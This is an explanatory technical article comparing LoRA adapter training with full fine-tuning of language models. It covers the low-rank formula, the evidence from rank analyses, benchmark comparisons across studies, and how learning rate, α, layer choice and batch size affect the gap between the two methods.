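# What it costs to confine a language model's updates to adapters instead of retraining all its weights

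## What is an adapter, and how does it differ from updating every weight?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted step by step during training. After the first long round of training, developers usually train the model further to teach it a specialist subject, a conversational manner or one company's conventions. There are two broad ways to do this. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. In adapter training, developers freeze the trained model, called the base model, and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls the de facto standard for fine-tuning large models efficiently.

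An adapter is small, and anyone who stores it separately from the base model can swap or remove it. But a model trained with an adapter may learn less from the same data than one whose weights are all updated. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how much less it learns, and in which kinds of training.

### Weights and full fine-tuning

A language model's weights are stored in rectangular tables of numbers called weight matrices. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by its matrices to produce a new list. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each layer has six of these matrices. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two are in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

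Training runs examples through the model, measures how badly it predicted them (the loss) and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning repeats this procedure on new data. If W is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W' is the matrix after, the update is ΔW = W' − W, which has as many freely adjustable entries as W. Each task therefore needs its own fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, which takes up another 350 gigabytes.

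*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for adapters, defines the family by two properties, parameter efficiency and modularity. Adapters are older than LoRA. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small trainable modules into the language model BERT and left its original weights unchanged. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, their method came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning while adding 3.6% more weights per task. But modules like these slow the model down because they run in sequence with the original layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured a slowdown of 21 to 30% on GPT-2 medium for single short inputs. LoRA instead puts the added weights in parallel with the original ones.

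### The LoRA formula

For each weight matrix that it adapts, LoRA uses

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA thus has the same shape as W. The inner width r is the adapter's rank, and the developer picks it to be much smaller than d or k. An input goes through W as before. It also goes through A, which squeezes it down to r numbers, and then through B, which expands those to d numbers again, and the model adds the two results. Training changes A and B only. (Some papers swap the two letters.)

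A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model at the first step. A and B can't both start at zero, because the training signal for B is multiplied by A and the signal for A by B, so neither would ever change.

The constant α, which is divided by the rank r, sets how strongly the adapter's output counts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the division by writing BA as a sum of r pieces, each one column of B times one row of A. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected size of the first update doesn't depend on the rank. A developer can then change the rank without searching again for a good learning rate (the size of each training step), at least for short runs. Thinking Machines used an α of 32 throughout, while Hu and colleagues set α to the first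 rank they tried and left it there, since changing α does roughly what changing the learning rate does.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical case of a 4096 by 4096 matrix with a rank-16 adapter. The matrix has 16.8 million weights, while B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. The adapter's size is proportional to its rank. At rank 256 it is an eighth the size of the matrix, and at rank 2048 it has as many weights as the matrix. The developer also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually two of the four, but later practice is to adapt every matrix in the layer.

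### Rank and singular values

An adapter can change every entry of W, but not all of them independently. The adapter's rank measures this restriction.

The matrix with rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9) has nine entries, but each row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the matrix equals the column (2, 1, 3) times the row (1, 2, 3). Its rows have only one independent direction, so its rank is 1. Changing the 9 to a 10 raises the rank to 2, because no single column times a single row equals the new matrix.

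Singular value decomposition shows how much that second direction matters. It splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by strength. Each piece has an input direction (the pattern it responds to), an output direction (the pattern it adds to the result) and a strength, called the singular value. The first matrix above is a single piece of strength 14. The altered one has two pieces, with strengths of about 14.66 and 0.34, so the larger piece alone approximates it very closely.

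LoRA assumes that a few rank-one components make up most of a useful weight update. A full update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have up to 4096 of these components, while a rank-16 adapter can have at most 16. The adapter loses almost nothing if the few largest components capture nearly everything the model can learn from the training data, but it loses a good deal if the update's strength is spread over hundreds of them.

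### Beside the base model or merged into it

A trained adapter can stay beside the base model, with the model computing both paths for every input. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes some extra computation. Alternatively, the developer can merge the adapter by calculating W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, and the model runs at its original speed.

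Anyone who still has A and B can undo the merge by subtracting their scaled product, which recovers W up to rounding. Without A and B, the merged weights don't show which part came from the adapter. So training with LoRA produces a separable update, one that a developer can switch off without changing any others, only if someone keeps it separate.

The most common reason to use adapters is that they can be swapped. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists loading, adding, switching and deleting adapters as routine operations, and a server can keep many of them next to one copy of the base model. Adapters also help when an operator has to remove training data. *AdapterSwap* (2024) trains a separate adapter on each portion of the data, so deleting some of it means retraining only the adapter that used it. In the experiments,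 that adapter had less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model. After full fine-tuning, a developer who kept a copy of the old weights can also go back to them. But a second full update starts from weights that the first has already changed, so the developer cannot simply drop the first and keep the second.

However, an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. In a forum thread about Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, an app developer wrote that adapters had to be retrained whenever Apple changed its system model. Someone replied that Apple would no longer support adapters as of OS 27.

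A third reason is that adapters may be easier to inspect, though the evidence is mixed. A separate adapter shows exactly which numbers changed, and one with very low rank has little to examine. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-1 adapter for a model with 32 billion weights. At each token, every adapted matrix produces a single number, 448 in all, and many of these track recognisable concepts about as well as the model's own neurons do.

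Larger adapters are harder to interpret. One obstacle is that many different pairs of B and A give the same product, so comparing the raw numbers can be misleading. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) avoided this by taking the singular value decomposition of each update, then trained a classifier to infer from it what the adapter's training data contained. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 90 for facial features in the data of image-model adapters, but only 61 for emotions in the data of text adapters. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole instruction documents. By running the adapted model as well as reading its weights, they recovered 39 to 44% of the key instructions when training had stored the document's text in the adapter. When the adapter had learned only from answers shaped by the document,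 as is usual in practice, the same approach recovered 1 to 2%. A separate adapter is easy to locate, measure and delete, but nobody can yet reliably determine from it what it will make a model do.

### Three kinds of training

Whether an adapter performs as well as full fine-tuning depends heavily on what the training is for. Comparisons of the two often cover three kinds of training.

Continued pretraining further trains a base model to predict the next word of raw text, as in its original training, usually on billions of tokens from a new domain. Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages.

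Instruction tuning is supervised training on example prompts paired with good answers. The two instruction sets in the same study were roughly a two-hundredth the size of the raw text, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics (395,000 question-answer pairs).

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, the model learns from its own attempts at a problem instead of copying example answers. An automatic check scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One of Thinking Machines' runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each.

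Language models are usually trained in several stages. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, went through pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. A developer could use an adapter for one stage and update every weight in the others, so a result about one kind of training does not carry over to the others.

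### Where the idea came from

The assumption that low-rank updates are enough grew out of the question of why fine-tuning can adjust hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples and still work well on new ones. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) argued that fine-tuning solves a much smaller problem than the number of weights suggests. In its method, taken from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), training adjusts only a small set of values (for example, a few hundred), each of which shifts all the model's weights at once in its own fixed, random pattern. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of these values needed to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

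For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, that number was about 200 on a paraphrase test with 3,700 training examples, and about 800 on a test with 363,000 pairs of questions. Harder tasks needed more sliders. Larger models tended to need fewer, as did models with more pretraining, perhaps because they had already learned most of what the tasks required.

This result is striking, but it falls short of a case for LoRA in two ways. Reaching ninety per cent of full fine-tuning's score still leaves a gap. Also, a few hundred random patterns spread over all the weights will generally add up to a full-rank update, so a small number of sliders does not imply a low-rank matrix. Hu and colleagues said the intrinsic-dimension work had inspired them to hypothesise that updates have low rank as well, and they then tested that hypothesis.

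| Model | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Weights trained with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base (125 million) | GLUE average | 86.4 | 87.2 | 0.3 million |
| RoBERTa large (355 million) | GLUE average | 88.9 | 89.0 | 0.8 million |
| DeBERTa XXL (1.5 billion) | GLUE average | 91.1 | 91.3 | 4.7 million |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | Restaurant descriptions (E2E, BLEU) | 68.2 | 70.4 | 0.35 million |
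| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Questions to database queries (WikiSQL) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 4.7 million |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 89.5 | 91.7 | 4.7 million |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | Chat summaries (SAMSum, ROUGE-1) | 52.0 | 53.8 | 4.7 million |

LoRA equals or beats full fine-tuning in every row but one, and in that row a larger adapter of 37.7 million weights reached 74.0. But the full fine-tuning scores may be lower than the method could have achieved. Hu and colleagues took those scores for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 from earlier publications, while for LoRA on RoBERTa they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths themselves. Fully fine-tuned GPT-3 also scored slightly lower on MNLI than fully fine-tuned RoBERTa large did on nearly the same test (89.5 against 90.2), although GPT-3 is about 500 times larger. The two models differ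 in design, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that full fine-tuning could have raised GPT-3's score above 89.5.

The choice of tasks is the bigger problem. Most GLUE tasks require choosing among two or three labels, and GPT-3 was fine-tuned on about 56,000 examples for database queries (WikiSQL) and 15,000 for chat summaries. On WikiSQL, it scored 73.4 with a rank-1 adapter and 73.5 with rank 64. Hu and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the update needs very few directions. But because 64 times the capacity made almost no difference on WikiSQL, the result can't show whether a low-rank adapter would fall short on tasks that need more.

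Their analysis of the trained adapters supports the same conclusion. In the GPT-3 layer they examined, the update mostly amplified directions that were already present in the base weights but not prominent there, by a factor of about 20 at rank 4. This would be expected if the model already had the skill and fine-tuning only had to strengthen it. A small rank may not be enough to teach a skill the model lacks. Hu and colleagues noted in a footnote that if the new task were in a language other than the one used in pretraining, retraining the entire model could certainly beat a small rank.

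Biderman and colleagues judged the early test tasks "relatively easy for modern LLMs" and tested code and mathematics instead. They found that full fine-tuning performed much better than LoRA at the usual ranks. The gap can be small, however. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

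## How much less did LoRA learn in the first large comparison?

When Biderman and colleagues began their study, few researchers had compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models with billions of weights, and their results conflicted. Biderman and colleagues trained for far longer and found a wide gap between the two methods in some kinds of training and almost none in others.

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, on the Python code, mathematical web pages and two instruction sets described above. They applied LoRA to every matrix in every layer at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. In continued pretraining they measured progress at eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. For each point they lowered the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of the run, so that every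 model they compared had finished its training schedule. In instruction tuning they made up to 16 passes, or epochs, through the data.

They also used Tülu-v2-mix, a general instruction set of about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science and code. Ivison, Wang and colleagues had assembled it to train their Tülu 2 models, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023).

Most of the results come from two tests. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. The model attempted each one 50 times, and the score is the share of attempts that passed all the problem's automatic checks. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and the score is the share answered correctly. For Tülu-v2-mix, the comparison also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-bench, in which GPT-4 grades 80 short conversations. The table gives the scores after 20 billion tokens of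 pretraining or four epochs of instruction tuning.

| Training | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining | HumanEval | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics pretraining | GSM8K | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Code instruction tuning | HumanEval | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| Mathematics instruction tuning | GSM8K | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.642 |
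| Tülu-v2-mix | GSM8K | 0.275 | 0.270 | 0.335 | 0.291 |
| Tülu-v2-mix | MMLU | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Tülu-v2-mix | MT-bench (out of 10) | 6.00 | 5.73 | 5.83 | 5.84 |

### Continued pretraining

In code pretraining, full fine-tuning led at all eight measurement points. The best adapter needed 20 billion tokens to reach a score of 0.224, while full fine-tuning had reached 0.218 after 4 billion. The rank-16 adapter barely improved, from 0.143 after 0.25 billion tokens to 0.162 after 20 billion.

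HumanEval is a small test, though, and the final difference of 0.039 amounts to about six problems. Biderman and colleagues also ended up using the same learning rate for both methods in this part of the study. LoRA usually needs a higher one, so poor tuning may account for some of the gap.

The mathematics result is firmer, because GSM8K has eight times as many problems and the gap is wider. The base model scored 0.145. The best adapter peaked at 0.203 after 16 billion tokens and full fine-tuning reached 0.293 after 20 billion, so the adapter improved about two fifths as much. Up to 2 billion tokens the methods scored about the same, mainly because neither had learned much. By 4 billion, full fine-tuning had reached 0.224, higher than any adapter ever scored. The gap opened only as the data grew, which is what one would expect if the adapters were running out of capacity.

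### Instruction tuning

In code instruction tuning, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended on the adapter's rank. Full fine-tuning's best score was 0.497, after eight epochs. The rank-256 adapter matched it with 0.498 after four epochs, but an adapter of rank 16, a common choice, scored far lower, at 0.358, after the same four epochs.

Even the tie at rank 256 depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The HumanEval scores above use a low temperature of 0.2. When Biderman and colleagues raised it to 0.8, full fine-tuning beat every adapter, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or many.

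In mathematics instruction tuning, the best adapter scored 0.634 after eight epochs, while full fine-tuning scored 0.642 after four and had already reached 0.641 after two. Adapters of rank 16 never scored above 0.580.

The instruction data may explain the small gap here better than the reasons Biderman and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of the paper. Its makers produced it by rewriting problems from two training sets, one of them GSM8K's own, so the model was practising on problems closely related to the test questions, which is narrower than learning mathematics in general. Biderman and colleagues suggested that mathematical text is closer than code to the model's original training data because it contains more English. That doesn't fit the later pretraining runs, in which the gap was wider for mathematics than for code. They also suspected that GSM8K was too easy to test more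 advanced mathematics.

LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally after training on Tülu-v2-mix. LoRA's best scores were 0.509 on MMLU and 0.335 on GSM8K, compared with 0.507 and 0.324 for full fine-tuning. On MT-bench, every adapter came within one standard error of full fine-tuning, although that error is large because the benchmark has only 80 questions. Rank 16 was enough for conversation but again weaker in mathematics, where its best score was 0.280. These Tülu results are probably the most useful for an ordinary developer because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, people mostly use LoRA on broad instruction sets like this one.

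The study's estimates of the gap changed considerably between versions. In the earlier version, the best adapter scored 0.175 in code pretraining and 0.407 in code instruction tuning. For the revision, Biderman and colleagues adapted one more matrix in each layer and increased α in proportion to the rank. The best scores rose to 0.224 and 0.498, which halved the gap in pretraining and closed it in instruction tuning. In the earlier abstract, they wrote that LoRA substantially underperforms "in most settings". In the abstract they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, they limited this claim to "the standard low-rank settings".

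### The rank of full fine-tuning's change

Biderman and colleagues tested LoRA's low-rank assumption by examining the updates that full fine-tuning makes. They subtracted the base weights from the weights after code pretraining and applied singular value decomposition to the difference. Then they counted how many of the strongest components it takes to capture 90% of the variance, measured as the sum of the squared singular values.

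For the altered three-by-three matrix in the previous section, with strengths of 14.66 and 0.34, one component captures 99.9%. A 4096 by 4096 attention matrix in layer 26 of Llama-2-7B needed more than 1,500 components. The number of components needed was already 10 to 100 times the usual adapter rank at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, and it grew with further training. Feed-forward matrices needed more components than attention matrices, and the middle layers needed more than the first and last.

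An adapter of rank 16 can't reproduce such an update, but it may not need to. Biderman and colleagues concede that there may be a good low-rank solution that full fine-tuning doesn't typically find, and that reproducing the full weight change may require a higher rank than performing the task.

Random noise has high rank because it spreads evenly over all directions. In the paper's own analysis, adding a small amount of noise to a weight matrix made its singular values behave much as they do under full fine-tuning. Training on small random batches of text could similarly scatter many tiny changes across the weights, and these would count towards the variance whether or not they improved the model's code.

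The test scores also fit poorly with a strict reading of the 90% figure. After 0.25 billion tokens, the full fine-tuning update already had a high rank, but full fine-tuning was only about 0.01 ahead of the adapters on HumanEval. It had not learned much by then, so the adapters had little to match. Between the first and last checkpoints, the rank-256 adapter improved by 0.080 and full fine-tuning by 0.111. The adapter improved over two thirds as much, even though a rank-256 matrix captures far less than 90% of the variance in a matrix that needs 1,500 components to reach that level.

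Scores in both kinds of pretraining did rise with rank, so rank limited what the adapters learned. The spectral analysis is better read as an explanation of why small adapters might fall short than as a measure of how large an adapter has to be. A more direct test would keep only the strongest 16 or 256 components of the full update and rerun the coding problems.

### Earlier comparisons

The earlier studies disagreed partly because they tested different things. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to train LoRA adapters on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor. According to its abstract, the method preserves the performance of full 16-bit fine-tuning. But Ivison and colleagues noted that this comparison centred on MMLU, a test on which a model can do well with knowledge it already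 has.

Ivison and colleagues used QLoRA for their own models, hoping to save computing power, and compared it with full fine-tuning on a wider set of tests. The two methods scored similarly on MMLU at every model size. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges longer written answers against those of an older model, the model with 7 billion weights won 73.9% of the time after full fine-tuning and 56.1% after QLoRA. For the model with 70 billion weights, the figures were 86.6% and 78.6%. Averaged over all the tests, QLoRA was about 10% worse for the smallest model and 3% worse for the largest. They considered these results too poor to try QLoRA in the next stage of training.

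Biderman and colleagues later trained the same 7-billion-weight base model on the same data and found a much smaller gap. On GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues had measured 34.0% for full fine-tuning and 20.5% for QLoRA. Biderman and colleagues got 32.4% at best from full fine-tuning, but their adapters peaked at between 28.0% and 33.5%. The two teams set up the test slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain why only the adapters scored much higher. Ivison and colleagues compressed the base model and took their adapter settings from *QLoRA*, while Biderman and colleagues left it uncompressed and searched for a learning rate. Most of the original 13.5-point gap therefore seems to have come from how the adapters were trained.

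*Astraios* (Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) compared seven tuning methods on StarCoder, a family of open models for programming, at four sizes from 1 to 16 billion weights. Full fine-tuning did best overall and LoRA came close. With 7 billion weights, for instance, full fine-tuning scored 32.38 on writing Python functions and LoRA scored 32.01. The study only weakly supports the findings of Biderman and colleagues, who cite it as agreeing with theirs, because full fine-tuning led in only 15 of the 24 comparisons on writing, repairing and explaining code. At the largest size, however, it led in five out of six.

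Training also lasted only 200 steps, with one preset learning rate for full fine-tuning and another for all the adapters. At the end, full fine-tuning's loss was still falling, while the adapters' had more or less levelled off. Longer training might well have widened the gap.

Researchers had already had a similar argument about smaller models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues re-examined early claims of parity in 2022. Many earlier studies had chosen their best checkpoint on the same data they used to report the final score, which inflates the score. When Chen and colleagues used separate data for each step and repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

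### Comparisons on newer models

The comparisons from 2026 use newer models but fairly small supervised datasets, so they bear on the instruction-tuning results. None of them repeated the runs on billions of tokens of raw text, where the gap was widest.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from the AI company Baseten, is the broadest study, covering nine models from the Qwen3 and Llama families with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and trained on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks. Full fine-tuning did better in all 72 comparisons, so the difference is very likely real, but it was small. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest, in line with what Ivison and colleagues had found for larger models.

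There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 98% recovery rate. It measures how well the models predicted the example answers, not how well they did the customers' tasks. Also, a language model wrote the example answers, revising each draft until it passed an automatic evaluation, and such text may be unusually easy for another language model to learn.

Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, found the opposite order, with QLoRA learning more than full fine-tuning. To test facts the model couldn't already know, they took map data for 14 small cities and replaced all the names with invented codes. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions about which places lie where, then asked about the same facts in different words. At the checkpoints closest to 95% accuracy, full fine-tuning reached 76.1%, while QLoRA reached 79.4% at rank 8 and 94.6% at rank 32.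 However, the higher-rank adapters also caused heavy losses in unrelated abilities.

So adapters don't always learn less. But this is hardly evidence that they have more capacity, since full fine-tuning can make any change that an adapter can. The fully fine-tuned model stayed close to the base model by several measures, and it might have learned more at a higher learning rate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their two methods differed in optimisation as well as in compression. When they trained the same model on 94,000 worked mathematics problems, the two methods scored about the same. Full fine-tuning averaged 42.5% across six mathematics tests, and QLoRA averaged 42.6% at rank 16 and 42.0% at rank 32.

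Alderete and colleagues trained two models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With preset learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. They searched for both methods' learning rates in the same way on only one of the models, and there the two methods tied.

An average can also hide differences between the methods. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of how training on one task or language affects others, includes a small check of rank-32 LoRA against full fine-tuning. The average difference was 0.04 percentage points, which the paper treats as a sign that LoRA is an essentially unbiased substitute. But the two methods changed scores in the same direction in only about 67% of cases. The check also used the same optimisation settings for both methods. Since LoRA usually does best at a learning rate around ten times higher than full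 fine-tuning does, at least one method probably performed well below its best.

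## How much of the gap comes from poor tuning?

Every training method has settings that the developer must choose, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples that go into each weight update). LoRA adds the rank, α and the choice of matrices. A comparison is fair only if both methods get good settings, and LoRA researchers often haven't checked that they do. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate and only one had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

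In September 2025, Thinking Machines argued that a well-configured adapter learns as much as full fine-tuning, and as quickly, in most post-training. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because its Tinker service, according to its *LoRA Primer*, offers LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. The claim has held up fairly well for modestly sized instruction datasets, but it does not extend to continued pretraining, where the company accepts that LoRA falls behind.

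### The supervised experiments

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through Tülu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and through part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. For full fine-tuning and for each adapter rank, from 1 to 512, the researchers repeated the run at a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss any of those runs had reached at each step.

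They measured log loss instead of benchmark scores. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. It changes more smoothly than the share of problems a model solves, so small differences between methods are easier to see.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curves, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. With the 1-billion-weight model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the article says may be due to random variation.

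The article's claim of parity therefore applies only when the learning rate suits LoRA, the adapters cover all the layers (especially the feed-forward ones), and the dataset fits within the adapter's capacity.

### A higher learning rate

On Tülu 3, LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines then ran both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a formula for the best rate. In the formula, the rate depends on the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), and LoRA's rate is 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning at any width. In runs of under about 100 steps, a factor of 15 seemed to work better. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first, and the adapter learns faster as B grows.

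The *LoRA Primer* warns that developers who move their code from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep the old learning rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly. Nobody has a good explanation for why LoRA's best learning rate is 10 times higher. A simple derivation gives a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4096 and an α of 32, but Thinking Machines saw nothing like that in its experiments.

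Others have found different ratios. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 at every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. But each learning rate the researchers tried was roughly three times the one below it, so the next lower ratio they could have found was about 10. The runs behind the comparison also lasted only about 80 to 310 training steps.

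The ratio also depends on α. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) describes similar experiments with Llama 3 models and Tülu 3. With α at 16, LoRA again needed a learning rate about 10 times higher than full fine-tuning did. As the researchers raised α, the best learning rate for LoRA fell, and eventually LoRA worked well at the same rate as full fine-tuning. It also reached a lower loss than it had at any learning rate with the smaller α.

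The reason they give is that each training step changes both A and B. If the changes are ΔA and ΔB, the product BA changes by

BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA

The first two terms follow the training signal, but the third is a by-product of changing both matrices at once and may raise the loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first two terms and quadruples the third. Doubling α doubles all three, so their proportions stay the same. Thinking Machines, however, reported that it could not improve on its standard settings, including an α of 32, so the two groups disagree about how much better tuning can help.

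The table shows how these settings affected average benchmark scores in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*. Llama-2-7B was trained on 100,000 examples for each of the short tasks, which cover mathematics, code and common sense. For the long reasoning task, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 350,000 worked solutions.

| Training | Rank | LoRA at full fine-tuning's rate | LoRA, learning rate changed | LoRA, α raised | Full fine-tuning |
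|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 16 | 29.37 | 40.21 | 41.49 | 44.57 |
| Short tasks | 128 | 33.52 | 42.69 | 44.87 | 44.57 |
| Long reasoning | 64 | 35.06 | 39.55 | 39.41 | 44.06 |
| Long reasoning | 256 | 38.23 | 40.89 | 42.84 | 44.06 |

Changing only the learning rate closed 71 to 83% of the gap on the short tasks and about half of it on long reasoning. These figures probably overstate how much of LoRA's gap tuning can close. On the short tasks, LoRA's tuned scores are the best from a search, while the full fine-tuning scores come from an earlier paper that used a single learning rate. Full fine-tuning still scored higher on long reasoning at both ranks, which the researchers attribute to the capacity the task requires.

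Poor tuning can hurt full fine-tuning as well. For a model with 80 billion weights, the researchers behind *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* first set full fine-tuning's learning rate 2.6 times higher than their own rule advised. Once they corrected it, the two methods came within 0.003 nats of each other. (The nat is the unit of log loss. A difference of 0.01 nats means that the model gives each correct token about 1% less probability.)

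### Why rank barely changes the best learning rate

LoRA divides α by the rank, so the expected size of the adapter's first update is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves so close across ranks that its researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank. The curves separated later in training, but the best learning rate still changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

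Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out when this holds. Let η be the learning rate, n the model's width and s the number that multiplies BA (α/r in the usual formula). When A starts with random entries and B with zeros, one step changes the adapter's output by an amount that grows like the larger of

ηsr and η²srn

Training becomes unstable if the change is too large, and the adapter stops learning if the change shrinks towards zero. To keep the change steady as the model and the rank r grow, the learning rate η has to be proportional to 1/√(srn). With a fixed s, the best learning rate therefore falls as the rank rises, halving when the rank quadruples. If s is proportional to 1/r, the best learning rate doesn't depend on the rank, because sr is constant.

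The derivation relies on a simplified optimiser and a single trainable layer, but Chen and colleagues saw the same patterns when they trained a Llama model on Tülu 3. They also found that, with the 1/r division, training diverged at rates only slightly above the best one. If B starts with random entries and A with zeros, and s is fixed at 1, the best rate is again nearly independent of rank, and it matches the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer could then find a good rate with LoRA runs, which take less compute, and use it for full fine-tuning.

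### Adapters on the feed-forward layers

Many researchers followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that this makes performance considerably worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion weights. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not help further. The pattern was the same on a small reasoning dataset, in reinforcement learning and in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token.

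Thinking Machines tentatively explains why it matters which layers get adapters. Early in training, learning from one token changes the prediction of another to the extent that the two would change the weights in similar ways. The layers with the most weights usually contribute most to that similarity. In these models those are the feed-forward layers, so without adapters there, LoRA learns differently from full fine-tuning from the start, however high its rank. With adapters on every layer, early learning is approximately the same as in full fine-tuning. Comparisons that gave LoRA only attention adapters are therefore weaker evidence against it.

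### Smaller batches

In some experiments, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning when batches were large. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 at several batch sizes. With 32 examples per batch, LoRA trailed slightly and was catching up. With larger batches the gap was wider and persisted, and raising the rank did not narrow it.

The article suggests that the product BA is harder to optimise than a full matrix. The by-product term ΔB·ΔA could be part of the reason. A larger batch means fewer updates from the same data, so each update must be larger to make the same progress, and the by-product grows faster with update size than the useful terms do. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The large-batch penalty may not matter much in practice, since both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

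In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, searching for a new learning rate at each batch size. The choice of batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10%, and the smallest batches did not give the best results. The trend was similar for ranks from 32 to 256, and accuracy held up at larger batch sizes when the dataset was larger. The main experiments compare LoRA with its variants and not with full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a poorly chosen batch size hurts LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

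### Why tuning does not explain the pretraining gap

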